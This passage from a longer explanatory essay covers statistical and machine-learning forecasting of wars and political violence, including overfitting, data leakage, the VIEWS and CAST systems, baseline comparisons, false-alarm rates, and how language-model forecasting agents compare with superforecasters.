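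A decision tree finds interactions and thresholds automatically. The program tests many ways of dividing past cases in two and keeps the one that best separates wars from peace, then divides the resulting groups the same way. It might first separate countries that had battle deaths last month from those that didn't. Among the countries without battle deaths, it might then separate those where bread prices rose by more than 20%, and divide that group by whether the government excludes a large ethnic group from power. The forecast for a new country is the share of past cases in its final group that ended in war.

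But the groups soon become very small. Ten successive yes-or-no divisions can produce 1,024 groups. If the records contain 100 wars, there is on average about one war for every ten groups, so many of the resulting probabilities will be unreliable. Random forests reduce this problem by averaging hundreds of trees. Each tree is fitted to a different random sample of cases, and each division can use only a random selection of variables, so the trees make different errors, which partly cancel out. Gradient boosting instead builds small trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

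Researchers can also make a model pay a price for complexity, a technique known as regularization. Instead of choosing the weights that fit the past most closely, the program minimizes

error on past cases + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

The number λ sets the size of the penalty on the variables' weights. A variable keeps a nonzero weight only if it reduces the error by enough to justify the penalty, so a model described as using 300 variables may have started with that many and kept only 15. Researchers usually choose λ by hiding some of the past cases from the model and checking which value gives the best forecasts for them.

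Researchers have to turn text into numbers before they can add it to a table of variables. One way to do this is topic modeling, which Murphy, Sharpe and Huang (2024), in *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting*, list among the methods that conflict researchers have adopted. A program finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to appear in the same articles, such as "troops," "ceasefire" and "shelling." It then calculates what share of each month's news about each country belongs to each topic. Topic modeling is useful mainly because it reduces tens of thousands of different words to perhaps 15 variables while keeping much of the information.

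### Many variables and few wars

Using a long list of variables risks overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of past cases that won't recur. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) point out in *A Little Learning* that with enough attributes, one can always devise a rule that fits a set of known cases as closely as one likes. The rule then fails on new cases.

This problem is severe for wars because they are rare. Suppose a researcher has records on 100 countries, 5 of which went to war, and 200 yes-or-no variables, each as random as a coin toss. The probability that a given variable is "yes" in all 5 countries that went to war is 1/2⁵, or 1 in 32, so about six of the 200 variables will match every war by luck.

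The researcher now combines these six variables into a rule that forecasts war when all six are "yes." The rule catches all five wars. A peaceful country has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six, so the rule will give one or two false alarms among the 95 peaceful countries. But the variables are still coin tosses for new countries, so the rule will miss about 98% of future wars despite fitting the original data so well.

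A worthless variable can match every past war by luck. Adding variables makes this problem worse, but having more wars in the records would help a great deal. The table shows how many worthless variables would match every past war by luck, on average.

| Wars in the records | 20 variables | 200 variables | 2,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 6 | 63 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |

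Real models don't have to fit the past cases perfectly, so they can still overfit with 20 wars or many more. Regularization and averaging help, and testing on hidden cases usually exposes the worst failures. But with only five wars, hiding a fifth of the cases leaves about one war to test on, and a model can get one war right by luck. Researchers who try dozens of models and report the one that did best on the hidden cases are even more likely to pick a lucky model.

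Researchers can get tens of thousands of rows by counting each month in each country as a separate case, but the months of one long war are not independent examples of how wars start. A model can learn a lot from those months about whether fighting will continue, but much less about onset, the start of a conflict where there was none.

People overfit too. Fischhoff and Slovic showed volunteers stock charts and told some of them which stocks had later risen or fallen. When these volunteers predicted the direction of other stocks, they were right 49% of the time, about chance, but their average confidence was 64%. In another experiment, the researchers expected volunteers to learn nothing from ten labeled samples of European and American handwriting. The volunteers classified 77% of new samples correctly, compared with 53% for people who had studied the same samples without labels. Ten samples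 were enough because European and American handwriting differ consistently. Whether a few dozen wars are enough depends on whether they have something equally consistent in common, and adding variables can't guarantee that they do.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of what thousands of variables can add to a forecast is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used data from a study that had followed children born in large US cities around 2000. The data covered 4,242 families from the child's birth to age 9, with 12,942 variables for each family, drawn from sources including interviews with parents and teachers, psychological tests and observations of the home.

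The organizers asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades and perseverance ("grit"), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had taken part in job training. Teams saw the outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the other half. 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many made with machine learning. Only the organizers could see the final test outcomes, and even they did not learn the scores until the end, which made it hard to overfit or cheat.

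The measure of accuracy was R², which for yes-or-no outcomes such as eviction is the same as the Brier skill score. The reference forecast was the average outcome among the families whose results the teams could see.

The best predictions scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Salganik and colleagues compared these with a simple regression that used four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. The best submissions were only slightly more accurate than this regression, which was more accurate than many of the other submissions.

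The choice of method made little difference. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and combining them gave no substantial improvement. For eviction, layoffs and job training, the errors were largest for the families who had experienced the event. This pattern matters for forecasting war, because leaders care most about the rare cases.

These results may not apply directly to countries. A country's outcomes average over millions of people, which smooths out much of the luck that affects one family. The challenge involved predicting outcomes six years ahead, while conflict forecasts often look a few months ahead. Salganik and colleagues stress that predictability is likely to vary between settings.

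In other respects the challenge was easier than forecasting wars. The teams had outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, so they could learn from the period they were predicting, which forecasters can't do. They also had about 2,100 families to learn from and unusually careful measurements. The result is therefore a strong reason not to assume that a very rich dataset will make forecasts much better, though it doesn't show that one couldn't do so for wars.

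### Leakage in civil war prediction

For a while, research on civil war seemed more encouraging. Murphy and colleagues write that random forests and other flexible methods have spread through the field since about 2010, and credit these methods with improving its predictions. Several papers reported that such methods were far more accurate than logistic regression. That would be good evidence of hidden interactions and thresholds, which flexible methods are designed to find.

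Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, checked this claim in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023). They examined 12 papers on civil war prediction whose data and code they could obtain. Four reported that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, and all four had leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression.

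One source of the leakage was the way researchers had filled in missing values. If nobody recorded a country's income for 1990, a program can estimate it from similar rows in the table. This is reasonable if the program uses only the rows used to train the model. But if it also uses the test cases and the column that shows where war broke out, it may fill a gap in a war year with a typical income from other war years. The estimate then contains information about whether there was a war. The more gaps are filled this way, the more of this information a flexible model can use, which raises its test score even though it has learned nothing about what causes wars.

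Such errors are common. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 research fields. In medicine, too, machine learning has performed about as well as logistic regression in fair comparisons, and its apparent advantage has come mostly from comparisons with a high risk of bias.

The corrected results show that the most striking evidence that complex models forecast civil war better than simple ones was invalid, though they don't rule out that complex models are better. A government should not believe a claim of this kind until someone else has rerun the analysis. The best protection is to publish forecasts before the events, so that the outcomes can't leak into the data used to build the model.

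### When the extra variables are bad

Variables that describe conflict-prone countries often have gaps and errors, so each one a researcher adds may make the data worse, although a model can in theory ignore a useless variable. Murphy and colleagues describe a study that could make no forecasts for a third of African countries because observations were missing. Almost one country in four has gone 15 years without an agricultural census. In half of African states, the average gap between nationally representative surveys of people's livelihoods is 6.5 years, while most wealthy countries run several such surveys a year.

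Researchers who use many variables must either leave out countries with poor data, which tend to be the countries most at risk, or fill in the gaps with estimates. A short list of variables that are available everywhere may cover the world better.

Even the most basic variable, the number of people killed, depends on which killings a dataset includes. For Mexico in 2021, one widely used dataset recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and another recorded 28, because only the first includes killings by unnamed armed groups. A model given both numbers has two variables but not twice as much information, and it can't detect that the numbers differ because of definitions.

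Automated coding of news produces more data but also stranger mistakes. In June 2019, one system classified 25 events between the United States and Iran as comparable in severity to nuclear war, although most were hostile statements. Another system recorded an article about a hippopotamus attack at Victoria Falls as a conflict between the United States and Zimbabwe. Random mistakes like this may cancel out over millions of articles. The mistakes about Iran are more worrying for a leader in a crisis because the system made many of them at once, about two adversaries, at a time of real tension.

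### Whether more reading helps

Language models avoid some of these problems because they don't need anyone to turn events into columns of numbers. For example, they can distinguish a verbal dispute from an armed conflict. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested how news affects these models' forecasts, using questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date in July 2025.

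Their system searches a million articles from 60 news sources. It cuts each article into passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are most similar, and gives them to the language model along with the question. To prevent leakage, the researchers allowed only articles published at least a month before the answer was due.

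On 207 practice questions drawn from *The Guardian*, giving models retrieved news improved their accuracy by 9–18%, depending on the model. The gains leveled off after five passages, or about 2,000 words. The machine's advantage over an analyst was in finding the few relevant pages among a million articles.

The plateau has several possible explanations. News articles repeat each other, so the sixth passage may contain nothing new. The system ranks the passages by relevance, so later ones are probably less useful, as the handicappers' later variables were. Or the models may have been too weak to combine many pieces of evidence, in which case today's much stronger models might gain more from additional passages. The questions also came from a single newspaper and had short answers, usually names or places, so one well-chosen article may be almost enough to answer them. Forecasting whether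 two countries will go to war might require evidence from many more sources.

Chandak and colleagues also trained a small language model on about 50,000 past forecasting questions generated automatically from news. In a separate experiment with another small model, accuracy kept improving as they added training questions. Training on 10,000 filtered questions produced a better forecaster than training on 30,000 unfiltered ones, many of which contained their own answers.

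These encouraging results come from having more cases to learn from, not more variables per case. In the table above, that corresponds to moving down a column, which reduces overfitting. A statistical model of war onset can learn only from past wars, but a language model can also learn from elections, court rulings and appointments. Some of what it learns from them, such as how often official deadlines slip, may carry over to forecasts of war. Nobody knows how much training on ordinary news questions improves forecasts of the rare decisions that start wars.

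### The questions for which extra inputs pay

According to the Center for the Study of Intelligence, judging whether a military division is ready for combat depends largely on data, because analysts broadly agree on what to look at and how to combine it. A missing report on fuel or spare parts can change the answer, so more complete information makes the judgment more accurate. On political questions, analysts lack an agreed theory of which facts matter, so the same reports support several interpretations and extra detail mostly adds confidence rather than accuracy. By this reasoning, more inputs should improve a forecast of whether an army could attack next month more than a forecast of whether its government will order the attack.

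Extra variables also help when there are many past outcomes to learn from. Researchers who forecast monthly deaths in hundreds of districts can test thousands of times whether rainfall or food prices improve the forecast, but wars between major powers are too rare for that. Since past violence is the strongest predictor of future violence, other variables have the most room to help in countries that have been peaceful, though those countries also have the fewest outbreaks of fighting to learn from.

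News improves forecasts most when something relevant has happened since the model's training ended. One report that a parliament has scheduled a vote, or that an army has canceled all leave, can help more than hundreds of economic indicators. An older model with access to that report might forecast better than a newer one without it.

Salganik and colleagues recommend that, before using a complex model, policymakers ask whether its accuracy is good enough for the purpose, whether it beats simple models and experts in the same setting, and whether any improvement justifies the additional cost of building, testing and understanding it. A defense ministry could cheaply run a four-variable model alongside the complex one and score both on future events. It should also check whether the complex model would have changed any of its decisions, because under the cost-loss rule a better score has no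 value otherwise.

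## Forecasting wars and unrest from data on past events

Governments and researchers have used statistical models to forecast political violence for decades, and at least two organizations now publish such forecasts for every country. The models are fairly good at identifying where existing violence will continue but much weaker at anticipating new wars, which are what leaders most want to know about.

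### Three American programs

In 1994 the CIA set up the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics who advised the US government on which countries were vulnerable to failure, as Murphy and colleagues recount. Its best-known model, published in 2010, used only a few variables, such as the type of government and infant mortality. Two years ahead, it distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with more than 80% accuracy.

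DARPA, the US military's research agency, began the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2007. Its software extracted records of who had done what to whom from news reports and used them to forecast rebellions, ethnic violence and international crises. ICEWS gave researchers a very large set of coded events, but it also classified hostile statements between the United States and Iran as comparable to nuclear war.

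EMBERS, a system funded by the intelligence research agency IARPA, forecast civil unrest in ten Latin American countries starting in November 2012. It used data from tweets, blogs, news and economic indicators. Outside evaluators scored its warnings, and its developers reported that it beat base rates and anticipated both the rise and the decline of Brazil's protests in June 2013. Protests are much more common than wars, so a model has far more past cases to learn from.

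### How VIEWS makes a forecast

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) is a public forecasting system run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. Every month it forecasts how many people will die in state-based conflict (fighting in which at least one side is a government) in each of the next 36 months, according to PRIO's *VIEWS* project page.

The forecasts start from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's list of violent events, which gives the date, the place, the groups involved and a best estimate of the deaths for each event. VIEWS adds up the deaths each month in each country and, for Africa and the Middle East, in each cell of a grid, with cells about 55 kilometers across at the equator. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months have no recorded deaths.

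The researchers then add variables to each row. Some describe the history of violence, such as last month's deaths, the time since the last death and the fighting in neighboring areas. Others describe the population, economy, climate and political institutions. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation describes a version with more than 250 variables, covering over 30 years.

VIEWS trains its models separately for each number of months ahead (Hegre 2020). To train a six-month model, the researchers pair each January's variables with July's deaths, each February's with August's, and so on. For a one-month model, they pair January's variables with February's deaths. The short-range models can therefore depend more on recent fighting, and the long-range ones more on conditions that change slowly. VIEWS then combines the forecasts of several models. In one test, the researchers gave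 the system data only up to December 2015 and had it forecast every month from January 2016 to December 2018.

Earlier versions forecast the probability that deaths would pass a threshold. A threshold of 25 deaths treats a month with 30 deaths the same as one with 3,000, and in 2022 the team introduced a model that forecasts the number of deaths, which ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities in armed conflict* (2022) presents. Forecasting numbers creates another difficulty, because a few enormous wars can dominate the training. Researchers often reduce their influence by training on a logarithm:

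magnitude = ln(deaths + 1)

On this scale, an increase from 0 to 100 deaths adds 4.6, while an increase from 1,000 to 1,100 adds only 0.1. The model therefore learns more from the start of serious fighting than from a small change in a large war.

VIEWS's main forecast is an average over possible outcomes, which can be misleading. PRIO (2025) published forecasts of battle deaths in 2026, and for the three deadliest conflicts they were far below the deaths already recorded in 2025:

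| Conflict | Deaths recorded in 2025 when PRIO published | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 59,600 | 28,300 |
| Palestine/Israel | 14,000 (January to October) | 7,700 |
| Sudan | 7,200 | 4,300 |

PRIO says that the forecasts tend to be conservative and that the model allows for the possibility that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza will end. Suppose a war has an even chance of killing 60,000 people next year or of ending immediately. The average forecast would be 30,000 deaths, which is far from either outcome. An aid agency that planned for the average would be badly unprepared if the war continued.

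The forecasts can also change quickly. The figure for Sudan had more than doubled in a month as the situation there worsened. Frequent updates are useful, but a forecast that rises after violence has increased partly reflects events that are already known.

### How CAST makes a forecast

The Conflict Alert System (CAST) comes from ACLED, a nonprofit in Wisconsin that pays about 150 researchers to record political violence around the world. CAST forecasts the number of violent events rather than the number of deaths. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, it covers battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in every country and province for each of the next six four-week periods, and ACLED updates the forecasts weekly. For April 2025, CAST forecast 14,267 events worldwide (ACLED, 2025).

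CAST uses gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one after another, and learns from data since January 2018. Many of its variables come from ACLED's own records, including recent violence, the kinds of armed groups active, violence in neighboring provinces and peace agreements. It also uses population, infant mortality and measures of political institutions.

The model forecasts provinces and countries separately, and the provincial forecasts may not add up to the national one. For example, it might forecast ten battles in each of a country's three provinces but 36 in the country as a whole. A further step adjusts the forecasts as little as possible to make them add up.

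ACLED also gives a high and a low estimate. To set them, it simulates how the model would have done in the past, records the errors for each place, and chooses a range wide enough to have contained a given share of the outcomes, such as 95%. This is a reasonable way to express uncertainty about a continuing conflict. But where a province has always been peaceful, the errors will have been small, so the range will tend to be narrow and make a new war there look almost impossible.

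The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, from spring 2026, cites as a success CAST's correct forecast of two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023 in the Brazilian state of Ceará, where criminal factions had been fighting. However, CAST covers so many provinces that some of its forecasts would be exactly right by luck. ACLED publishes accuracy figures for past forecasts alongside the new ones, and its dashboard shows the recent average number of events in each place. But its methodology doesn't test whether CAST's forecasts are more accurate than simply using that average, so it is hard to tell how much the model adds.

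### Comparisons with "no change"

PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Major wars often last for years, so someone who copied the previous year's list would also get many right. A fair test has to compare the model with a forecast that nothing will change.

von der Maase (2025), in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, makes this comparison for the 2020 version of VIEWS and for HydraNet, a neural network he developed that uses only the history of deaths. The test covers Africa from 2016 to 2018, divided into grid cells and months, and about 0.5% of these cell-months had violence.

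The main measure is average precision, which is calculated from a list of all the cell-months, sorted from highest to lowest forecast risk. For each cell-month that turned out to be violent, the calculation takes the share of violent entries from the top of the list down to and including that one. Average precision is the mean of these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.005 here.

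| Type of violence | No change | VIEWS (2020) | HydraNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a government | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Between other armed groups | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Against civilians | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Both models ranked risks much better than the no-change forecast for violence involving governments and violence against civilians. For fighting between other armed groups, VIEWS was barely better. HydraNet had the highest average precision for every type of violence despite using far fewer inputs, which supports the view that most of the information these models use comes from data on recent violence.

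The models do less well on Brier scores. For violence involving governments, VIEWS scored 0.0046, while always forecasting a probability of 0.5% would have scored about 0.0050. HydraNet scored 0.009, which was worse than the no-change forecast's 0.007. HydraNet is therefore good at ranking places by risk, but its probabilities are poor. The ranking may be enough for an agency deciding which places to watch, but a leader applying the cost-loss rule needs accurate probabilities.

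Accuracy also declines with time. HydraNet's average precision for violence involving governments fell from about 0.6 early in the three-year test to below 0.25 by the end.

VIEWS's developers have also run public contests. In the first, teams had to predict changes in the number of deaths. Hegre and colleagues report that most of the models, including very sophisticated ones, did worse than a forecast of no change. The models were usually weak at predicting outbreaks of conflict in places that had been peaceful.

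A second contest asked for a probability distribution, meaning a probability for each possible number of deaths. Its main measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to numbers and is better when lower. For every possible number of deaths x, the forecast probability of at most x deaths is compared with what happened (1 if there were at most x deaths, 0 if there were more). The score is the sum of the squared gaps. For example, suppose a forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. If nobody dies, the forecast scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01. If 101 people die, it scores 0.9² × 101 = 81.81.

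Hegre and colleagues scored four very simple forecasts for all countries from 2018 to 2023:

| Forecast for each country | Average CRPS |
|---|---|
| Deaths will stay at about the last known month's level | 158.2 |
| Nobody will die | 56.8 |
| Any month from the past 20 years, from anywhere in the world | 56.2 |
| Any of that country's last 12 months | 49.4 |

The no-change forecast did worst because of its score for 2023, which was 679, compared with 54 for forecasting no deaths anywhere. The war in Tigray, Ethiopia, is probably the reason. It was extremely deadly in October 2022, the last month of data available for the 2023 forecasts, and ended in a ceasefire in November. The no-change forecast can therefore be a very weak standard, and a developer who reports beating it may not have achieved much.

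The developers call the forecast based on the last 12 months "Conflictology." It uses no economic or political variables and no machine learning, but it is hard to beat. The contest had 13 teams, whose methods included random forests and the kind of neural network that underlies language models. They submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before the events, which prevented leakage. PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading the rankings for both countries and grid cells in February 2025. Those rankings covered only part of the contest period, but they are still a reason not to assume that a complex model must be better.

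More recent models may have improved on VIEWS. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that its neural network was substantially more accurate than VIEWS between August 2024 and July 2025. Most of the network's accuracy came from data on recent violence and how violence spreads between neighboring areas, while slow-changing economic and social variables added little to short-range forecasts. But the researchers tested the network after the events had happened, so the result is weaker evidence than a win in a live forecasting contest.

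VIEWS can also exaggerate how widely violence will spread. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) examines the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS's forecast closely resembled a map of the previous year's deaths, blurred into the surrounding cells. It forecast more than seven deaths in 19 cells, but only 7 cells had that many. A competing model forecast 8 such cells. That model's developers published the example, so it may not be typical, but it illustrates how a forecast that is right about the region can still lead planners to send aid to the wrong districts.

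### Why new wars are harder

All these models depend heavily on data about past violence. In a country at war, last month's deaths help predict next month's. In a country at peace, the count has been zero for years, as it has in nearly every other peaceful country, so the model has to rely on variables such as income or type of government. These change slowly and may look the same the year before a war as they did a decade earlier. They can help identify fragile countries but rarely predict when violence will break out.

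Corrado Scognamillo, who works in the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit, told The Economist that his team considers only three public models useful, including VIEWS and CAST, and only in places where there is already strife. He thinks all models appear unreliable at forecasting new conflicts because the available data often miss the real trigger. For example, a rise in inequality may be less dangerous than a change in how people perceive it.

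Some triggers are small incidents, and others are one leader's decisions. Murphy and colleagues describe how protests spread in Syria in 2011 after the authorities tortured teenage boys who had painted graffiti on school walls. In November 2020, Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, sent troops into the Tigray region, starting the war that later made the no-change forecast badly wrong. He had won the Nobel Peace Prize for making peace with Eritrea, and foreign governments broadly believed that the danger had passed.

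People also find new wars hard to foresee, even when they have money at stake. Murphy and colleagues cite research on government bonds, whose prices should fall when investors expect a war. The research found that investors widely underestimate the risk of war and often seem surprised when fighting begins. So the models' weakness is not in itself a reason to prefer human judgment.

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, an April 2025 study based partly on interviews with British and American officials, reached a similar conclusion about AI in general. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They blamed the scarcity of good data on rare events and the difficulty of modeling individuals, who may act impulsively and whose intentions are hard to infer even from secret intelligence. They expected rapid progress, and AI has advanced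 greatly since then, but stronger models still have few past wars to learn from.

### How rare events produce false alarms

Even a good model will produce many false alarms about rare events. Take 10,000 cases, each of which might be one country in one month, and suppose that 100 of them are onsets. A model catches 80% of the onsets and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. It therefore raises

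0.80 × 100 = 80 true alarms

0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false alarms

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are correct, and the model misses 20 onsets. It classifies nearly 95% of all cases correctly, but a model that never raised an alarm would get 99% right. Readers therefore can't interpret accuracy figures like the task force's 80% without knowing how rare the event is and how many alarms were false.

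The same model would look excellent if violence were common. The table keeps its error rates fixed and changes only the number of events.

| Events in 10,000 cases | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

This is partly why users can trust a model's forecasts about continuing wars but distrust its forecasts about new ones, even if it separates dangerous cases from safe ones equally well in both. In practice, it usually separates them less well for new wars, which makes those forecasts even less reliable. For half of the alarms about 100 onsets to be correct, the model would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8% without missing any more onsets.

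An alarm that is correct 14% of the time is very informative when the base rate is 1%. The risk in flagged cases is 14 times the base rate, while the risk in cases without an alarm is only about 0.2%. However, a leader who hears six false alarms for every true one may stop listening.

### The case for using the models anyway

Developers and other supporters of these models have several answers to the onset problem. One is that agencies should use a model to rank risks rather than to announce wars. In the example above, an agency that examined only the 575 flagged cases would review less than 6% of the total but find 80% of the onsets. If each case took an analyst a day, the agency would need about seven days for each onset it found, compared with 100 days if it chose cases at random. Murphy and colleagues recommend a modest role of this kind, in which forecasts help analysts notice conflicts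 they weren't expecting.

I consider that a strong answer when the response to an alarm is cheap.

The case for acting on a forecast is much weaker when the response is expensive. Under the cost-loss rule, a 14% chance of war justifies a protective action only if the action costs less than 14% of the loss it would avert.

Forecasters can also publish probability distributions instead of averages. Hegre and colleagues argue that a single number is least informative before large-scale violence starts in a peaceful place, which is when warnings would be most useful. An average of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60% chance of two deaths and a 40% chance of none, or a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none. Only the second includes a risk of serious fighting. A distribution would show that risk, but the 1% still has to be well calibrated, and checking that takes hundreds of similar cases.

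Developers are also looking for variables that change before the first deaths. One team in the second VIEWS contest combined data on past conflict with 15 topics drawn from a large collection of news articles, which may reveal rising tension while the death count is still zero. Von der Maase points out that newspapers concentrate on national events, so they are less helpful for forecasting which district will turn violent.

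The contests can't show whether this kind of forecasting works for new wars, because their main scores combine new and continuing conflicts and a few huge wars dominate the results. In the tests of simple forecasts, Ethiopia and Ukraine accounted for nine of the ten largest errors. A better test would score only places that had been peaceful for several years, and compare each model with the base rate of new wars in such places.

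VIEWS's early forecasts drew attention to southern Cameroon and northern Mozambique, which the developers described as new conflicts. Fighting had begun in both places in 2017, before VIEWS started publishing forecasts in 2018, so the forecasts were evidence of skill at anticipating how a young conflict would develop, not at forecasting its onset. *ViEWS 2020* then reported some signs of declining risk in both countries for 2020 to 2022. In August 2020, insurgents in northern Mozambique captured the port of Mocímboa da Praia. A forecast of lower risk does not rule out further violence, but the example suggests that these models can also miss escalation.

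### Who uses the forecasts

Civilian agencies have adopted the models despite these weaknesses. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service use VIEWS, while UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST, according to The Economist. Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, has also trained NATO officials to use it. Germany's foreign ministry helped pay for the second VIEWS contest.

The University of the German Armed Forces in Munich is building Germany's defense ministry its own "prediction hub", which will include images from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras. The developers hope to find clues in traffic, street life and the way protesters gather and disperse. Such images could be more current than economic statistics, but they may be more useful for detecting unrest that has begun than for forecasting it.

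Hegre and colleagues write that organizations use forecasts to try to prevent escalation or, "more realistically," to limit its consequences. Aid agencies can limit the consequences of a war without knowing exactly why it will happen. For example, on April 1, 2026, the International Organization for Migration forecast that drought, floods and fighting would drive 304,362 people in Somalia from their homes within three months. Nearly three weeks later, one of its data scientists thought the forecast might be only a few percent off. Somalia's crises were already well known, so the forecast was about how many people they would displace, and these models are best at predicting scale.

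Adoption is weak evidence that the forecasts improve decisions. An agency can add a forecast to its dashboard and then do what it would have done anyway. To measure the benefit, it would have to record what its staff planned before they saw the forecast and what they did afterward.

### RAND's forecast for Iran

RAND completed a system called Integrated Strategic Forecasting in February 2026. That spring, during an uneasy truce between the United States and Iran, The Economist asked RAND for the system's forecast on a popular uprising in Iran. The system's estimate was a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026, which was higher than many experts would have given.

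The system made this forecast without classified intelligence, and nobody vetted its inputs or outputs, although people normally do so when a government agency commissions a forecast. Anthony Vassalo, who leads RAND's work on prediction technology, nevertheless called the system "the better crystal ball" that policymakers have long wanted.

The question and the answer also concern different events. An uprising can fail, and a regime can fall to a coup or a foreign army without an uprising. To score the forecast, a government would need to define the predicted event precisely, including whether a new supreme leader would count as replacing the regime.

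The forecast runs until December 31, 2026, but one outcome can't show whether 20% was a good estimate. RAND's system was also only a few months old, so it had little public record. A useful test would be to have the system and government analysts answer the same set of many precisely worded questions, without seeing each other's forecasts, and to score both after the events.

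## How language models compare with the best human forecasters

The best forecasting systems that use language models are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the questions in public contests. In 2022, the best model that Zou and colleagues tested answered 65% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 92% for the human crowd, and as late as mid-2025 professional forecasters still easily beat these systems. It is much less clear how well the systems would do on questions that rarely appear in contests, such as how an adversary would respond to a blockade.

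### How a forecasting agent works

Language models forecast poorly when they see only the question. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models up to 1,500 recent questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, without news or search access. Four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, where lower is better, while always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.216. Their Brier skill scores, which measure improvement over that baseline, were only about 0.11 to 0.15.

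A forecasting agent is a program that gives one or more language models search tools and a procedure to follow. To forecast whether a parliament will ratify a treaty by June 30, an agent might break the question into sub-questions, such as whether the parliament has scheduled a vote and how often similar votes have been delayed, and then search for answers. Cassi AI's agent works roughly this way, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The agent filters its search results for relevance and recency, several models make forecasts, and another model analyzes their reasoning and produces a final probability.

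The forecasting platform Metaculus runs simpler agents and publishes their instructions. The model receives the question, the exact rules for settling it, a summary of recent news and today's date. Before answering, it must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also tells it that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The program repeats this five times and combines the probabilities.

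Combining forecasts improves accuracy for machines as it does for people, but adding weak forecasters eventually reduces it. In a spring 2026 contest, teams of two to ten top bots were more accurate than the best bot alone, but a team of all 173 bots was clearly less accurate than the small teams.

Many developers then correct the probability for habitual overconfidence or underconfidence. A common method, called Platt scaling, converts a probability p into a new one, q:

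log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Developers choose a and b to fit earlier forecasts whose outcomes they know. If a is 0 and b is 0.8, for example, a forecast of 95% becomes 91%. Metaculus (2026) reviewed eleven of its own analyses and found that this correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. It also found that choosing one of the newest models had long made the most difference, and that a good procedure helped about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

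An agent's main advantage is the amount of research it can do on every question. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a skilled forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes Preseen's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitoring Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour, an agent can do research that would take the forecaster a week. Agents also make mistakes that a careful person would avoid. Some can't open certain web pages, and developers have caught bots treating an open question as settled and giving a nearly certain answer.

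### Likely parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of machine forecasters. Each round has 500 questions, half of which are "dataset questions" that a program generates from records such as ACLED's conflict data, economic statistics and share prices. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

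In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems had likely become as accurate as superforecasters, with Cassi's performing best. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system was also the first machine to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

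ForecastBench reports accuracy on an index, where B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions:

index = (1 − √B) × 100

In September 2026 the superforecasters scored 68.9 points, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8, according to Tim Harford's column in *Al Bayan*. Always answering 50% earns about 50 points. The scores correspond to adjusted Brier scores of about 0.097 for both the superforecasters and the AI system, and 0.138 for ordinary people.

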